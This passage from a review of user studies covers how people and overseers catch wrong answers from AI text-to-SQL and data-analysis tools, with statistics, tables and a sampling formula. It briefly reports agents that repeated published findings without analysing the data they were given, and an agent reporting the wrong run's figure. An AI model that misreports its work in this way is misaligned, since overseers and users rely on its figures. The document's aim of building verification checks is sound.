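| Right answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

After adjusting for the mix of tasks and people, the researchers put the time saved at 31%. The accuracy gap is less certain. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would turn up about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The product timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 tasks. Without that session, the scores are 50% and 64%. The researchers found no sign that the product made people more accurate, and it may have made them less accurate.

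In both groups, more than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without errors and returned plausible results. One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the product submitted a query that matched any name containing "Adam", so it also counted Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. All four could read SQL and could see the query on screen.

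The participants also talked while they worked, and 11 of the 20 recordings were clear enough to analyse. When people using the product had said something like "okay, looks good" during a task, their final answer was right 57% of the time, against 38% when they had not. For people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. With so few recordings, neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Voiced confusion was a better guide to whether the answer was right. With the product, people were right 31% of the time when they had sounded confused and 67% when they had not. By hand, the figures were 57% and 88%. Managers should probably give more weight to an analyst's confusion than to their satisfaction.

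These failures were mostly plain errors, because the tasks left little room for misreading. Each came with a hint that named the columns and the calculation, such as "most orders" meaning the highest count of `order_id`. But in the Adam task, the hint and the reference query differed on whether to count the hyphenated Adam-Troy Castro. Six participants had followed the hint, and counting their answers as correct widens the accuracy gap to 47% against 68%. Without hints, participants would have had to check what the question meant as well as whether the SQL was sound. They also earned a flat $100 however many answers they got right, so they lost no money by accepting a plausible result.

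Newer models help people repair a query they already know is wrong. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people up to four complex queries containing errors. On most tasks they could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and on one they had only a search engine. They completed 32 of 43 tasks with ChatGPT and 5 of 16 without it. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and completing a task does not mean the repair was right. Nearly three quarters of the prompts asked for help with understanding the query or with a limited step, while the rest asked the model to do the diagnosis or the repair. Some participants withheld information from the model so that it would stay a sounding board.

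Everyone in that study had the requirements in writing and knew that the query had a fault. The bookkeeper has no such warning about the 90. If the bookkeeper suspected the number, a current model could probably explain the query in a minute, but the study doesn't show that people with better models become suspicious more often.

### People who cannot read the query

Most people who ask a database questions in plain language cannot check the answer by reading the SQL, so designers explain it in other ways. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, tested three amounts of explanation on 97 students with no programming background. Each student judged whether 30 answers were right. One group saw only the model's confidence score. Another also saw which words in the question had influenced the model most. The last group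 saw all of this and a step-by-step description of the query in plain English, with the table each step produced.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgments correct | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 68.8% | 49.5% | 60.4% | 17 |
| Score and highlighted words | 68.6% | 48.6% | 59.9% | 18 |
| Score, highlighted words and steps | 72.8% | 45.3% | 60.9% | 36 |

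Seventeen of the 30 answers were right, so a student who accepted everything would have scored 56.7%. With explanations, the groups scored only three or four points higher. The fullest explanation doubled the reading time but did not change overall accuracy. By these rates, the students who saw it accepted about 65% of all answers, compared with 61% in the other groups. The difference is only about one answer in 30, but the extra acceptances included both right and wrong answers.

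The confidence score helped little because most scores were above 95%, whether the answer was right or wrong. Students also learned after each judgment whether they had been correct, which real users do not. Even with that feedback, only the group with highlighted words improved during the session, and the other two got worse.

The study used T5-base, a small model that answered 58% of Spider's questions correctly. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are probably harder to notice. People who rarely see an error may also check less, so the study could as easily overestimate as underestimate how well current users catch errors.

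Studies outside databases support the same conclusion. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), about scientists who use an agent to analyze their own tissue data, cites an experiment in which explanations made people accept more AI recommendations whether or not they were correct. It also cites a study of 28 pathology experts, who gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it agreed with a mistake they had already made. A bookkeeper who vaguely expects March to come to about 90 is therefore less likely to notice the error than one with no expectation.

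Business users can miss mistakes even when they are warned about them and offered a bonus for finding them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales. A highlighted note on each task said that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. Every analysis had at least one flaw. Participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

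One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people noticed. In a second survey, the researchers split the explanation into clearly marked steps, and eight of nine people noticed. When the explanation also listed two alternatives for the steps, only four of nine noticed. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but seldom the ones the alternatives were about. Some participants found the alternatives too technical. With nine or ten people per version, the numbers are rough, but the clear steps seem to have helped people notice an obvious flaw, and the alternatives had no consistent effect.

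This matters for the idea of stating assumptions and showing several labelled answers. The alternatives in Virk and Liu's study were methods, such as another way to measure a model's error. A business user should find it much easier to judge between "orders placed" and "payments received", but the study is a reason not to assume that people will use the alternatives they see.

Participants also noticed what the AI did wrong more readily than what it left out. Although they worked in marketing, most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. The missing status filter in the March query that returns 140 is a similar omission. The AI was Llama 3.1, an older open model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers corrected the explanations by hand where necessary. The study therefore tested whether people could find the flaw in an accurate description.

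### What makes checking work better

People do better when they can act on an explanation. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that also describes the query in plain steps. A user can point at a column name in a step to see that column in the database, click on the step to see the table it produces, and rewrite the step in their own words. The system then changes the SQL to match. In the paper's example, a user asks about the first quarter of 2022, and the step reads "Keep the records where month is January". She changes it to cover January to March and adds a step for the year.

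Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried this interface and two older ones. All three used the same model to write the SQL. One older interface asks multiple-choice questions, and the other lets users swap words in the query through drop-down menus. Participants had ten minutes for eight tasks with each interface.

| | SQLucid | Drop-down menus | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query right | 48% | 48% | 51% |
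| Tasks completed, of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Completed tasks that were right | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Confidence in the result, of 7 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

People who had never used SQL solved 5.4 tasks correctly with SQLucid, nearly as many as fluent SQL users (5.9). A smaller study with eight people suggests that the written steps accounted for most of the accuracy. With the steps alone, 81.6% of completed tasks were right. Adding the links to the data and the intermediate tables raised this only to 84.3%, though people also worked faster and felt more confident.

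Rai and colleagues' results differ sharply, even though their fullest explanation also showed steps and intermediate tables. One likely reason is that their students could only vote yes or no, while SQLucid's users could change a step and see what happened. Another likely reason is that SQLucid's users spent longer, around a minute and a half on each completed task, compared with 36 seconds per answer for the students with the fullest explanation. Rai and colleagues found that people who spent longer on an explanation generally judged better, except when the explanation was only a confidence score.

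Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study in which people who corrected wrong queries with a step-by-step view, a diagram or a chatbot did no better or faster overall than people who edited the SQL directly. The errors in that study came from stronger models and were harder to fix, and the tools did little to help people check their repairs. SQLucid was tested by its own designers, with an older model whose first query was wrong half the time. With a model that is nearly always right, users might stop reading the steps. They may also be overconfident, since average confidence was 6.4 out of 7 although 15% of the completed tasks were wrong.

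Professional analysts check in a less orderly way. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 people at a software company examine analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs code. Participants could see the code, a plain-language explanation and every intermediate table. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error.

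In 41 of 52 checks, people began by reading the explanation or the code to find out what the AI had done. When something looked odd, they often checked the data to see whether the numbers made sense. Their quickest tests relied on ordinary knowledge, as when one person thought 2,800 flights in a day was too many and another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Someone checking the top-rated Nivea products looked at the original table and found a separate brand, Nivea Men, that the AI had left out.

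One of the errors was a misreading much like the bookkeeper's. The question was how many items bought in November were returned. The AI counted units, but the person who needed the figure wanted the number of different products. One participant used the AI's explanation to work out what the answer should be, then approved the result because it matched. The participant had already adopted the AI's misreading, so the check didn't catch it. A user can guard against this by writing down roughly what they expect, and what should count towards it, before reading the explanation.

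Participants also had a detailed description of what the analysis was for. A colleague who reviews an answer at work may have only the question, and then the AI's interpretation of "items" seems right whichever one it chose.

### What an overseer can do

An *overseer* is someone responsible for the whole system, such as the head of a data team. Overseers usually don't know what a particular user meant by a question, but they see many answers over time and can set up checks that no single user would.

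Waiting for users to complain is a poor way to catch wrong answers. If a system gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and users judged them as well as the students in Rai and colleagues' study did on average, they would reject about 24 of the wrong answers and 283 of the right ones. Only one complaint in 13 would be justified, and 26 wrong answers would be accepted. Real users aren't asked to judge each answer, so they would presumably complain less about both right and wrong ones.

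**Known totals.** Many companies have figures that are already agreed, such as audited accounts, tax returns or bank statements. An overseer can ask the system for the same figures and compare. The shop's bank statement shows that 70 arrived in March. The system's 90 is 20 too high because it includes the lamp order of 30, which the customer paid for in April, and omits the mug order of 10, which was placed in February but paid for in March. Tracing the difference to these orders shows that the system counted orders placed in March instead of payments received.

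A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. If the mug order had been worth 30, both readings would have given 90 in March, and only a comparison of several months would have told them apart. A total can also match when it comes from the wrong source, as happened in the revenue comparison at Thumbtack, the online marketplace. The system may not have calculated the figure at all. In trial runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents repeated published findings from their training data without analysing the dataset they were given. So an overseer should keep the agreed totals where the system can't read them and confirm that a query actually ran.

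**Test questions with agreed answers.** A company can keep a fixed list of questions, agree on the answer to each, and rerun the list whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the database. It runs the questions on a frozen copy of the data so that the correct answers don't change. If the model starts adding the join to `order_items` after an update, "What was revenue in March?" returns 150 instead of the agreed answer, and the test fails that day.

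The wording of the list decides whether it can expose misreadings. Data teams tend to write careful questions, and careful questions have fewer readings. It is better to use what people really typed, and to enter the question once for each kind of asker:

| Question | Asker | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was revenue in March? | Bookkeeper | 70 |
| What was revenue in March? | Sales manager | 140 |

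A system that always returns the same unlabelled figure must fail at least one of these, as with the paired users in ABISS. The frozen data should also include cases where the readings give different figures, such as an order that a customer has paid for but not yet received.

**Logs that record the reading.** Most systems can store the question and the SQL. An overseer who has hundreds of these to look through also needs the choices in a form that a program can count:

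```yaml
question: "What was revenue in March?"
asker: bookkeeper
orders_counted: completed
date_used: order_date
result: 90
asked_user: no
```

With such entries, the overseer can list every revenue question in a month and see that bookkeepers received figures by order date while the accounts use payment dates. They can also find people who typed the same words and got different readings. When someone reports a misreading, the overseer can find and warn everyone else who received a figure computed the same way.

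When an agent runs many queries, the log has to link each reported figure to the run that produced it. The agent might compute both 90 and 70, then report March payments as 90 when the correct figure was 70. Searching the log for "90" would wrongly confirm the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studied numbers in papers written by AI agents, recommends checking which run produced a number instead of whether the number exists somewhere. In its test, an automatic checker could certify 23% of claims this way with more than 90% precision. Most of the remaining claims were also traceable, so the paper advises sending them to a person instead of counting them as failures. Copying values into reports directly from the result files would prevent most of these mix-ups. None of this tests whether the query used the right reading of the question.

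### How many answers to review

An overseer can also pick answers at random and have someone check them properly. If a share $w$ of all answers is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one wrong answer is

$$1-(1-w)^n.$$

If a share $w$ of answers is wrong, checking $n$ of them gives a $1 - (1 - w)^n$ chance of finding at least one wrong answer. When 5% are wrong, 59 checks give a chance of $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or about 95%. The number of checks needed for the same chance rises quickly as wrong answers become rarer or reviewers miss more of them. If reviewers recognise only a share $s$ of the wrong answers, $w$ in the formula becomes $w \times s$.

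| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks needed if reviewers recognise all of them | Checks needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Suppose a company checks a sample of 59 answers and finds no errors. If its reviewers are good at spotting errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, but it could still be 2%, or 20 wrong figures in every 1,000. If they find three errors, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Sampling estimates the error rate but does little to protect individual users. If 100 of 2,000 answers were wrong, checking 59 would catch about three errors and leave the other 97 in users' reports.

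The formula also assumes that a reviewer could in principle recognise each error. Like an automatic checker, a reviewer who sees only the question, the query and the result cannot recognise a misreading, so $s$ is zero and no number of checks is enough. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* shows this with reviewers who had doctoral-level training in statistics. They made 120 judgments of 40 AI analyses, three for each, without knowing that an AI had written them or which prior belief it had been given. They found analyses on both sides of each question free of major errors, although the two sides had often reached opposite conclusions. The analyses were sound, but the reviewers could not tell from one of them that another would have reached the opposite conclusion.

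A review meant to find misreadings has to include the person who asked the question. The reviewer can run queries for the other plausible readings and show the asker the labelled results. This takes a few minutes per answer and should happen soon, while the asker still remembers what the figure was for.

Random sampling is inefficient when errors are concentrated in one group. If 3% of questions come from bookkeepers and the system misreads all of them, 59 random checks have an 83% chance of including at least one. Checking a few questions from each role would find the problem, because any bookkeeper's question would reveal it.

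### What companies know so far

The user studies do not test these organisational checks, and the case for them relies mostly on logic and arithmetic. The Thumbtack study comes closest to oversight in practice because it compared finished answers with complete logs and the company's official sources, but it covers only 30 answers from one firm.

Even if every company published its incidents, the reports would understate how often silent misreadings occur, because a company can report only the wrong figures that somebody noticed. An executive who plans next year's stock around 140, when the question they meant to ask would have returned 90, may blame the forecast rather than the query.

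Ipeirotis and Zheng most want a measurement of how often people catch a query that is plausible but wrong. They propose planting such queries and counting how many each group finds. A company could do this in a training exercise with its own staff and data. It should plant misreadings as well as faulty joins, and tell each participant what the figure is for, because otherwise nobody could tell that a misreading was wrong.

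### Which check exposes which figure

The checks differ most on whether they can catch the 90 that the bookkeeper receives when they wanted 70:

| Check | The faulty 150 | The 90 when 70 was meant |
|---|---|---|
| Count rows and orders | Exposed: three rows for two orders | Passes: two rows for two orders |
| Compare with all March orders (140) | Exposed: completed orders cannot exceed all orders | Passes |
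| Colleague reads the SQL | Exposed if they notice the join | Passes unless they know the purpose |
| Test question with 90 as the agreed answer | Exposed | Passes |
| Test question entered for a bookkeeper, agreed answer 70 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Compare with the bank statement | Exposed | Exposed |
| Asker sees the labelled readings | Exposed if 150 appears beside them | Exposed |

A program can run the first two checks on every answer without knowing anything about the asker. The 90 is a correct total of March's completed orders, so it passes every check that tests only for that. Every check that exposes the misreading uses information from outside the query: the bank's record, the bookkeeper's own judgment, or a test that someone wrote after talking to a bookkeeper.

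Checking a number against a fixed outside total can mislead when that total measures something other than what the asker wants. If the sales manager wants the figure that comes to 140 but receives 90, an overseer who compares the 90 with the bank statement will correct it to 70, which is even further off. Choosing the right total requires finding out what the manager will use the number for.
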